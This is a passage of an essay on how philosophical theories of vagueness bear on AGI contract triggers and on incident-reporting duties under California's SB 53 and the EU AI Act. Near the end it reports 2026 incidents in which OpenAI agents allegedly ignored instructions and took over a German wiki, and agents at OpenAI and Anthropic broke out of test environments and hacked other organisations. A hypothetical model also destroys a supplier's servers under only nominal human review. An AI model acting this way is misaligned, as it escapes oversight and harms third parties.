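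On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not publishing the panel's criteria or naming its members. In a joint statement with Microsoft the following February, OpenAI (2026) said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but didn't repeat the definition.

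Two months later the companies changed the terms again. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is surely right about the payments, and Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* also notes that Microsoft will get its share even if OpenAI declares AGI before 2030. So Brockman's remarks about GPT-6 Astra in September didn't put any of the revenue share at risk. Willison's inference is less certain for the research methods, which the announcement doesn't cover.

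### A fact, a declaration, a finding or a date

A trigger is a condition in a contract that starts or ends a right or duty. OpenAI and Microsoft used or considered four kinds of trigger, and a system that is a borderline case of AGI causes a different problem for each.

| Trigger | Example from the two companies | What may be unclear if the system is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Whether the condition is met at all |
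| A party's declaration | OpenAI's board determines that it has attained AGI | Whether the board made a declaration, and made it honestly |
| A panel's finding | Independent experts verify the declaration | How the experts should treat a borderline system |
| A date | Payments run through 2030 | Nothing that concerns AI |

The debt depends directly on whether the system is AGI only when the trigger is a fact, and theories of vagueness give different answers to that question. The 2019 definition describes such a fact. The profit test includes a number but is still vague, because the reported wording requires only that the systems have the *ability* to generate the profits, and "ability" has borderline cases. A system could have that ability years before anyone has counted the money, so people would have to estimate future sales. Requiring that the system "has generated $100 billion in audited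 profits" would remove most of the difficulty.

If a contract depends on a declaration of AGI, the parties need to know what somebody announced, which is usually but not always easy to find out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI and Microsoft didn't treat this as the declaration their new contract described, and it would be hard to argue that they should have. The more serious problem is that somebody with money at stake decides where AGI begins. OpenAI was paying, so it had a reason to declare early.

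A panel has less reason to favour one side, but its members may still disagree about what they are supposed to do. Suppose all five experts on a panel agree that model 7,000 is a borderline case of AGI. If they are told to verify a declaration only when they are satisfied that it is correct, they should refuse. If they are told to verify it unless it is clearly mistaken, they should accept. Neither instruction requires them to agree on a theory of vagueness. But if they are told simply to decide whether the system is AGI, their theories can affect their votes and therefore the result. A supervaluationist might refuse to verify anything indeterminate, while someone who shares Wright's liberal view of borderline opinions might vote yes.

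A fixed date avoids these problems, but it ignores how capable the systems are. According to Reuters, OpenAI had originally insisted that exclusive rights to its technology would revert to it once it achieved AGI, and its purpose was not only to set how long payments would last. "Through 2032" gives Microsoft the same rights whether the systems of 2031 are weak or better than people at everything. In the October 2025 terms, the rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", and "appropriate" is at least as vague as "highly autonomous".

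### Ten borderline months

In an imaginary contract, Ruth's company pays Tomas's company $100 million a month, and the payments end "when AGI is reached". It names no judge and no final date. Until the end of February, the best system is clearly not AGI. From 1 March to 31 December it is borderline, and on 1 January it is clearly AGI. How much does Ruth's company owe for the ten borderline months?

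| Reading of the contract | Amount owed for the ten months |
|---|---|
| The duty ends when AGI is no longer clearly absent | $0 |
| The duty ends only when AGI is clear | $1 billion |
| Payments fall in proportion to the degree of truth | $500 million |
| The duty ends on one unknown date, with even odds across the period | $500 million on average |

For the third reading, suppose the degree to which "AGI has been reached" is true rises evenly from 0 to 1. The degree averages 0.05 in March, so Ruth's company pays $95 million. In April the company pays $85 million, and so on down to $5 million in December. The ten payments add up to $500 million.

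An epistemicist gets the same figure as an expected value. If the duty ended at some unknown moment in the period, and every moment is equally likely, the expected length of the remaining duty is five months. But the amount actually owed could be anything from nothing to $1 billion, with only a 10% chance of being within $50 million of the average. An arbitrator can still award $500 million, but under this contract that means finding that AGI arrived at the end of July. She can't order half a payment for each of the ten months, although the total would be the same, because no end date would produce those payments.

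Supervaluationists should also be wary of splitting the difference, since they will say, as they did of Leila's bet, that there is one correct answer but it is indeterminate which. A degree theorist might prefer the third reading, but "end" normally means to stop rather than to dwindle.

The contract could limit the amount in dispute without resolving the question. If it also ended all payments on 30 June, Ruth and Tomas could dispute at most the four months from March to June, or $400 million. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar in October 2025 when they agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

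Letting one side declare AGI would be much less even-handed. If Ruth's company could declare it once it honestly thought AGI had arrived, it could do so on 1 March and owe nothing. If only Tomas's company could declare it, that company could wait until 1 January and collect the full $1 billion. American law imposes a duty of good faith on parties to a contract, and English courts limit dishonest or irrational uses of a contractual power. Neither would help much here, because a reasonable person could honestly choose any date in the ten months.

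### The standard of 2019 or the standard of the dispute

For a contextualist, the whole $1 billion could depend on whether the contract uses the standard at signing or the one at settlement, the same question that arose for Leila's bet. Suppose Ruth and Tomas signed in 2019, when a day's work without help would have counted as highly autonomous. By that standard, AGI might have arrived before March, and Ruth's company would owe nothing. But if people expect several months of work without help by the time of the dispute, the system might still fall clearly short in December, and the company would owe the full amount.

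Under a fairly settled rule, courts generally interpret a contract by what its words would have meant to reasonable people in the parties' position when they signed. This favours the 2019 meaning, and stops a party from gaining or losing a large sum because the public's expectations have changed. A contextualist can accept this rule, and so can an epistemicist, who may think that the hidden boundary of "highly autonomous" was in a different place in 2019.

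The older standard can be the harder one to meet. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which Brockman signed, described AGI as able to master "a field of study to the world-expert level" and to master more fields than any one human. A system could beat ordinary workers at most paid jobs and still not meet that description. Microsoft might have cited the description as evidence of what both companies had in mind, and OpenAI might have replied that the two companies put the Charter's definition in the contract instead.

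It also isn't obvious that 2019 would be the right year for OpenAI and Microsoft. They signed a new definitive agreement in October 2025, so a court might well have looked to what the words meant then. They said in February 2026 that the definition was unchanged, but that doesn't settle which year counts, because the parties can keep the same words and adopt a new standard for applying them.

A contract may also leave unclear which year's work counts, a problem that has little to do with vagueness. Suppose there were 100 equally valuable kinds of work in 2019, and AI now outperforms people at 60 of them. People have since taken up 80 new kinds of work, equally valuable, at which AI does worse than they do. AI then outperforms people at most of the work of 2019 but at only a third of the work that exists now. Adding "as of the date of signing" to the contract would remove this uncertainty,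 but "highly autonomous" would be as vague as before.

### What courts do with a vague term

A court would first look for evidence of what the parties intended. In *Frigaliment*, a well-known American case from 1960, a Swiss buyer had ordered frozen chicken and received old birds fit only for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant young birds suitable for frying. The judge studied the negotiations, trade usage and government regulations, and found that the buyer hadn't proved that the contract used the word in that narrower sense. Such evidence can settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by favouring one meaning over another, but it can settle a vague word only if the parties had something more precise in mind, such as a week without help. Model 7,000 would then fall short of the contract's standard instead of being a borderline case.

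If there is no such evidence, the losing side may argue that the term is too indefinite to enforce. In 1941 the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van partly "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms varied too much for anyone to say what the parties had agreed. But in 1932 it had enforced an option to buy timber of "fair specification", because a court could work out what that meant from the trade and the parties' earlier dealings. American courts often ask whether the terms give them a basis for identifying a breach and choosing a remedy.

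A term can have borderline cases without being indefinite in this sense. Otherwise courts could enforce very few contracts, since "reasonable", "prompt" and "material" all have borderline cases. The term "AGI" gives a clear result for model 1 and for model 500,000, and a judge would be reluctant to throw out a contract that two companies had been performing for years. A judge who did find the term indefinite would also have no clear remedy. Striking out only the words "when AGI is reached" might leave Ruth's company paying with no end date.

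The doctrine of indefiniteness is compatible with epistemicism. An epistemicist holds that every vague term has a sharp boundary, including "hire-purchase terms", but can still accept the judges' decision that the agreement was uncertain, because a court cannot base an order on a boundary that nobody can find. The doctrine is about what judges can work out from the evidence, and they may fail to work it out either because there is no answer or because the answer is hidden.

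The choice among theories can change what is owed when one side has the burden of proof. Suppose a court asks Ruth to prove, for each month she wants to stop paying, that AGI had probably been reached. If the boundary is an unknown date, equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, the probability passes 50% at the end of July, so her company owes $500 million. If Tomas instead has to prove for each month that AGI had probably *not* been reached, he can do so until the end of July, and the company owes the same amount. Under Hartry Field's rule, however, a person who knows that a system is borderline has a credence of 0 that it is AGI and 0 that it isn't, so whoever has the burden fails in every month. Ruth's company then owes $1 billion if the burden is hers and nothing if it is Tomas's.

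This would be a large practical difference between theories, but it depends on courts handling borderline cases in a way they normally don't. Judges ask for proof on the balance of probabilities when people disagree about what happened, such as whether an engineer stepped in on the fourth day. They usually treat the meaning of a contract as a matter of interpretation. A judge who decided that "highly autonomous" meant a week without help would give reasons from the contract's text and purpose, not a probability. Her order would be the same whether she thought she was finding an existing boundary or drawing a new one.

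Parties who distrust judges can agree to be bound by an expert's decision. English courts generally won't reopen that decision just because it was mistaken, provided the expert answered the question set in the contract and there was no fraud or bias. The Court of Appeal held parties to accountants' figures on this ground in *Jones v Sherwood*, a 1989 case about the sale of a company. If the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had worked the same way, the panel's answer about a borderline system would have been final, whether or not there was a fact for the panel to find. The companies could still have gone to court over whether the panel had answered the right question, and *Sources* said the arrangement looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

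Musk's litigation against OpenAI shows that a court can try a dispute involving AGI without deciding what AGI is. His 2024 complaint, which he later withdrew, alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI with GPT-4. The complaint, as reproduced by HackerNoon, relied on Microsoft scientists who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. That phrase suits a borderline case because both sides can quote it. When the later lawsuit went to trial in 2026, AGI was central to OpenAI's mission and therefore to Musk's claims, but The Information observed that it had "eluded direct discussion". The judge told the jury that the case was about broken promises rather than technology, and the legal question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

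### Hurricanes and new drugs

Insurers faced a similar drafting problem with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer may use their money to pay claims. According to Reuters, early agreements were opaque, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what was covered. Bonds have since moved towards easily observed triggers, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Reuters contrasts these with industry-wide insurance losses and a government's declaration of a state of emergency.

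A catastrophe bond can have a trigger that doesn't use the word "catastrophe". If the bond pays out at a wind speed of 130 miles an hour and the gauge reads 128, the insurer gets nothing, even if the storm has flattened a city. Insurers call this risk of a mismatch basis risk, and many accept it in exchange for a quick and certain answer. None of the four theories of vagueness would change the payment, since 128 is less than 130 on all of them.

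Ruth and Tomas could likewise end their payments when a system works for 10,000 minutes without help on an agreed set of jobs. They would have basis risk too, because a system might pass that test and still be bad at most other work. Unlike weather insurers, they would also face the risk that a company could train a model specifically to do well on the agreed jobs.

Contracts for buying biotech companies show another way to deal with a vague question. The buyer and seller may disagree about how much an experimental drug is worth, so the buyer promises a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. Reuters calls such triggers "non-debatable". The regulator still has to judge whether the drug is safe and effective enough, and some cases can be borderline, but the two companies only need to know whether it granted approval in time.

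An AGI panel could play the same role in principle. But the drug regulator already exists, works under published rules and decides for reasons unrelated to the merger. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to create their panel for a dispute between themselves, and no public body certifies AGI.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included a condition tied to AGI, but outsiders can't tell. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing, under terms still being negotiated. The securities filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) refers only to "specified milestones" or a listing, whichever came first. The milestone was redacted, and GeekWire described the link to AGI as speculation. Drecksler's *Amazon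 finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid the whole amount by early August, although OpenAI hadn't listed. If the milestone was AGI, Amazon accepted that OpenAI had reached it a month before the release of Astra. The milestone seems more likely to have been something easier to measure, such as revenue.

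## Does the choice of theory change how a vague legal trigger should be applied?

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their vague trigger with fixed dates once it became a nuisance, but an AI developer can't renegotiate a statute. When something goes wrong, the developer may have only a few days to decide whether the law requires a report. If the case is borderline, a court may later fine the developer for breaking a duty it had no way of knowing it had.

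### Numbers and vague words in two laws

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law for companies that train the most advanced AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an authority within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

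One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
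- evaded the control of its developer or user
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Roughly, this is a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread widely and has a significant effect on the EU's market, or on things such as public health and security. The providers must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from Article 55. The Act's definitions, online as the European Commission's *Article 3*, count an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of the following:

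- somebody's death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials still presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

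| Legal term | Numerical parts | Some of the vague parts |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | "Material", "serious injury", "meaningful human oversight" |
| "Frontier model" (California) | More than 10^26 training operations | "Material modifications" |
| "Systemic risk" (EU) | Presumption above 10^25 training operations | "Significant impact", "at scale" |
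| "Serious incident" (EU) | One death is enough | "Serious harm", "serious and irreversible disruption" |

The numerical thresholds are less precise in use than they look, because somebody has to decide what to count. Suppose a model's attack kills 30 people on Monday, and another attack by the same model kills 30 more on Wednesday. California's threshold is met only if the two attacks were a "single incident". The count of training operations automatically includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it includes other changes only if they are "material". If a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^24 on other changes, the law applies only if those changes count, which would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

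Under the EU's definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better one. Contextualism fits this well, although here the legislators wrote the shift into the definition.

### Two borderline incidents

A California case can be borderline even when the damage is far above the threshold. Suppose a shipping company uses a frontier model to hunt for hackers in its network. The model wrongly concludes that an attack is coming from a supplier's servers and wrecks them, acting within the permissions the company gave it. The supplier loses $1.4 billion of equipment and data. An engineer at the shipping company had to approve the model's actions in 36 batches. She spent about a minute on a summary of each batch and rejected two.

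Everybody agrees that the risk was foreseeable and material, and that the model hadn't evaded anyone's control. The developer must therefore report the attack to California as a critical safety incident unless the engineer's oversight was "meaningful". She did more than click a button but didn't check what the model was doing, so suppose her oversight is a borderline case.

For the EU, suppose an agent built on a model with systemic risk runs the greenhouses of a Dutch growers' cooperative. It turns off the heating on a freezing night, killing €300,000 worth of tomato plants. Nobody gets hurt, and the growers replant within weeks. It is unclear whether this is "serious harm to property". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or only vaguely described.

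### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. Scott Soames, a philosopher of language, asks whether it bans skateboards and imagines two possible purposes for it. If the legislators wanted to reduce pollution from cars and motorcycles, a sensible judge would allow skateboards. If they wanted to reduce crowding that had led to accidents on the paths, the judge would ban them. Soames thinks vague laws are valuable because they let legislators who disagree about hard cases leave them to judges who will know more.

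Soames's own theory, a form of contextualism, explains how this works. The rules of English only partly define "vehicle", so the ordinance neither covers nor excludes skateboards. The judge can't decide the case from the text alone, so she turns to its purpose, and her ruling fills the gap. He argues that epistemicists can't say the same:

1. If "vehicle" has a sharp boundary, the ordinance already bans skateboards or already allows them.
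2. A judge's first duty is to apply the law as it already is. She may turn to its purpose only when existing law can't settle the case.
3. If she can't know what the law already is, she should give the verdict that is most probably correct.
4. Skateboards are more like clear vehicles than like clear non-vehicles, so they are probably vehicles.
5. She should therefore ban skateboards in both stories.

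The same argument applies to the shipping company. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the engineer's oversight was *not* meaningful. By Soames's reasoning, an epistemicist judge must rule that the developer owed a report, whatever the legislators wanted. If the legislators mainly wanted officials to hear about dangerous attacks quickly, that ruling is right. But if they mainly wanted to learn how often AI systems do damage with nobody watching, she should probably rule that no report was owed, because the engineer was watching.

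Alex Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that an epistemicist can treat a law's purpose as evidence of where the boundary is. On Williamson's view, the boundary depends on how people use the word, and their goals in using it may be part of that use. If learning the purpose raised the judge's confidence from 60% to 75% in one story and lowered it to 35% in the other, she would give different verdicts while still trying to apply existing law.

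This shows that epistemicism leaves room for delegation, though perhaps less than Soames wants. If the legislators' goals moved the judge only from 60% to 55%, she would still have to give the same verdict in both stories. But step 4 is also weak. In Silk's account of the argument, the clear non-vehicle is the number 7, and a park bench is also more like a car than like the number 7.

The rule in step 3 matters at least as much as epistemicism does. A degree theorist who thinks it true to degree 0.6 that the oversight wasn't meaningful would also ignore the law's purpose if she had a duty to give the truer answer. A follower of Hartry Field, with a credence of 0 in both answers, would find neither more probable and could decide by the law's purpose. An epistemicist who rejects step 3 could do the same.

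A closing provision of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and the legislature stresses in its findings that authorities should learn of risks promptly. The text therefore gives a judge a reason to require a report about the shipping company, whatever her theory of vagueness.

Roy Sorensen, an epistemicist, argues in *Vagueness has no function in law* (2001) that vagueness can't be a useful way to delegate decisions. Delegating a question makes sense when someone else is better placed to answer it, and in a true borderline case nobody is. Even after finding out how fast a skateboard goes, a judge has no way to find out whether it is a vehicle.

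AI legislation gives this argument some support, because it shows that legislators can delegate without vague words. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as technology improves. But Sorensen's argument assumes that the judge's task is to discover whether the word applies. She can't discover whether the engineer's oversight was meaningful, but she may know much better than the legislators of 2025 whether the state needed the report. If she is allowed to decide on that basis, the legislators had good reason to leave the question to her.

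### An epistemicist law with no right answer

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott claims that vagueness makes the law indeterminate, so that some legal questions have no single right answer. He rejects epistemicism because it implies that a vague word always either applies or doesn't, which would make his claim false. Others argue similarly about strong discretion, a judge's freedom to decide a case on grounds that the law doesn't supply. They think judges need it if the law has gaps, but not if the law already contains the answer.

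Silk answers with an imaginary legal system in which three things are true:

- "Vehicle" has a sharp but unknowable boundary, so the legislators' sentence either covers skateboards or doesn't.
- In a borderline case, a judge breaks no legal rule by deciding either way.
- Her decision fixes what "vehicle" means in law from then on.

Here epistemicism is true, but there is still no single right way to decide the case. A judge could allow skateboards even if the legislators' sentence had banned them without anyone knowing. She has this freedom only in genuine borderline cases. Endicott might object that the indeterminacy now comes from the second rule and not from the vague word. That seems correct, but it supports Silk, because an epistemicist can accept or reject such a rule.

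Silk also describes the opposite combination, a contextualist law without discretion. Judges in this system must assume that the legislators' situation fixed one precise standard for a vague word, and they must apply that standard without relying on their own moral views. A contextualist can accept this rule for courts while holding that people in ordinary conversation often leave the standard unsettled.

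The two systems show that the combinations are consistent, but not that they are equally reasonable. An epistemicist who thinks a statute already contains the answer needs a reason to let judges depart from it. One reason is that judges can hardly have a duty to follow an answer that nobody can find. A contextualist needs a reason to make judges assume a standard that may never have existed, and one is that a single assumed standard might make rulings easier to predict.

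### Did the developer owe a report before the ruling?

Suppose the shipping company's model attacked the supplier on the night of 1 March, the developer sent no report, and in November a court rules that the engineer's oversight wasn't meaningful. If the law requires exactly what the statute's words require, then whether the developer had broken the law by the end of March depends on which theory of vagueness is correct.

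| Theory | Did the developer owe a report in March? | What did the November ruling do? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes or no, but nobody could know which | Found the law if the answer was yes, and misapplied it if the answer was no |
| Supervaluationism | It is indeterminate | Made law, by ruling out some sharpenings |
| Degree theory | To an intermediate degree, such as 0.6 | Made law, by treating a partly true claim as fully true |
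| Contextualism | It depends on the standard that applied in March | Found the law if that standard settled the case, and otherwise set a standard |

These answers can change even if the theory stays the same. In Silk's epistemicist system, no legal rule in March determined how a judge should decide, so the court exercised discretion in November. In his contextualist system, the court has to treat the duty as already settled by the statute's original standard and present its ruling as a finding.

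Silk suggests that even a discretionary ruling needn't change what the law requires. If people used "leg" only for tails, the sentence "horses have one leg" would become true, but horses would still have four legs. A ruling might likewise change what "meaningful oversight" means. After November, people could correctly say that the oversight on 1 March had never been meaningful, even if the same sentence would have been false in March. This avoids the odd claim that the engineer's oversight stopped being meaningful eight months after she gave it. It probably won't satisfy the developer, which had only the old meaning to go by in March.

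The word "discovering" could affect the fine more, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Suppose it learned of the *attack* on 2 March. If that is enough, it had until 17 March to report. But if it also had to discover that the attack *was* a critical safety incident, and nobody can know that in a borderline case, the 15 days never started. A court would probably choose the first reading, because the second would reward developers for not looking closely at their own incidents. The statute is ambiguous here, and epistemicists and supervaluationists could agree on how to resolve the ambiguity.

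### Fair notice

Courts are reluctant to punish people under a law that gave them no warning. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, though they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. EU courts apply a principle of legal certainty.

Vagueness seems to threaten the rule of law, because the law is supposed to guide people and can't guide them where it gives no answer. Endicott accepts that the law sometimes gives no answer, but he revises the ideal of the rule of law so that such gaps don't threaten it. An epistemicist can say that the law always gives an answer. Silk replies that neither response does much to reassure anyone who worries that the law can't guide people in borderline cases. If rulings in those cases look arbitrary and reduce public trust in the courts, they will do so whether the law had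 a hidden answer or none. On 2 March, the developer would have had the same statute and any official guidance to read under every theory of vagueness.

How much warning a developer gets depends mostly on that guidance, and there is little of it for general-purpose models in the EU. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but leaves out the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

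One could also argue that the developer had warning, because it could see that its case was close to the line. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1913 that a man's fate often depends on whether he judges a matter of degree as a jury will later judge it. Reporting was also cheap. Suppose a report costs $50,000 in staff and legal time, and the penalty for wrongly staying silent is $1 million. Then reporting is cheaper whenever the chance that a court would impose the penalty is above 5%. To estimate that chance, the developer has to predict what judges will do, but it doesn't need a view on whether "meaningful" has a hidden boundary or where that boundary is.

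In the EU, fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover. Even if the fine were only €5 million, a 1% chance of it would justify spending €50,000 on a report. If every provider reasoned this way, the AI Office would receive many reports of minor incidents, such as dead tomatoes.

### Incidents that OpenAI did and didn't report

OpenAI may have followed similar reasoning in 2026. In May, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a dormant German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident in early September and promised a framework for disclosing such events (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). On 7 September the Commission said it had received an incident report.

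Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the takeover doesn't obviously fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' chatter falls well short of serious harm to property. Hennis, whose firm sells training in AI compliance, adds that the Code of Practice OpenAI signed in 2025 made it easier to file, because its signatories agree that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also requires providers to take account of "near misses", a category that the Act doesn't mention. In California, by contrast, amendments to the bill that became SB 53 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

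OpenAI did not send the Commission a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), companies now decide how, when and what to report. But neither incident is necessarily a borderline case. The wiki takeover may have been clearly below the threshold, in which case all four theories imply that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

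Another dispute is about the scope of the Act. During the summer, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open within weeks, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

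Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its test. It is unclear whether a developer is still using a model for research once the model breaks into someone else's servers. The Commission will probably have to argue from the purpose of the exemption, much as Soames's judge does with skateboards, and it could do so under any of the four theories.

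### What is left for a theory of vagueness

Stephen Schiffer wrote in 2001 that philosophical theories of vagueness have nothing to offer legal theory, even if they are true. Andrei Marmor, a philosopher of law, suggests in a footnote that the choice of theory probably makes no difference in most legal contexts, but he doesn't argue for this. They seem to be right about the practical questions concerning the shipping company.

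| Question | Does the answer change with the theory of vagueness? | Does it change with the norm of adjudication? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the court rule that a report was due? | Only if judges must give the likelier or truer verdict | Yes, for example if purpose takes priority |
| Did the developer have fair notice? | No | Yes, because courts can demand more or less warning |
| Was there a duty in March? | Yes, if the law is just what its words say | Yes, if judges may decide borderline cases either way |
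| Did the ruling find law or make it? | Yes, on the same assumption | Yes, if judges must assume one original standard |

The third question could affect the fine. Suppose courts may penalise a developer only for breaking a duty that it clearly had at the time. Under supervaluationism, the developer of the shipping company's model had no such duty in March, so it pays nothing in November. Under epistemicism, it may have had one, and a court that thinks this 60% likely might order it to pay the full $1 million. A degree theorist might suggest $600,000, but under SB 53 the penalty depends on how severe a violation was, not on the degree to which one occurred. The difference disappears if courts penalise only breaches of duties that the developer could have known about, since an epistemicist court would then impose no fine either. That rule would be sensible for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

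Silk notes that Schiffer later allowed philosophers a small role. Schiffer still thought that judges should act the same way whichever theory is correct, but he accepted that technical work on vagueness may help to show what judicial interpretation can be. His example was textualism, the view that judges should follow the meaning of the enacted words. A textualist has more at stake than most judges, because she should try to apply the words "meaningful human oversight" if they already settle the case, but her method gives her no further guidance if they leave it open.

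The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson considers the reverse question, whether legal practice can show which theory of vagueness is true. He rejects Soames's argument because he disputes its assumptions about what a law's content is, and he warns that the relationship between language and law is too complex for quick conclusions. But he grants that legal practice counts against epistemicism to some degree, and his own account of legal content requires vague words to leave borderline cases undefined. Silk isn't sure what to make of this position. If an epistemicist can accept a rule that lets judges decide borderline cases either way, a court that treats such a case as open may be following that rule, so its practice is weak evidence that the words have no boundary.
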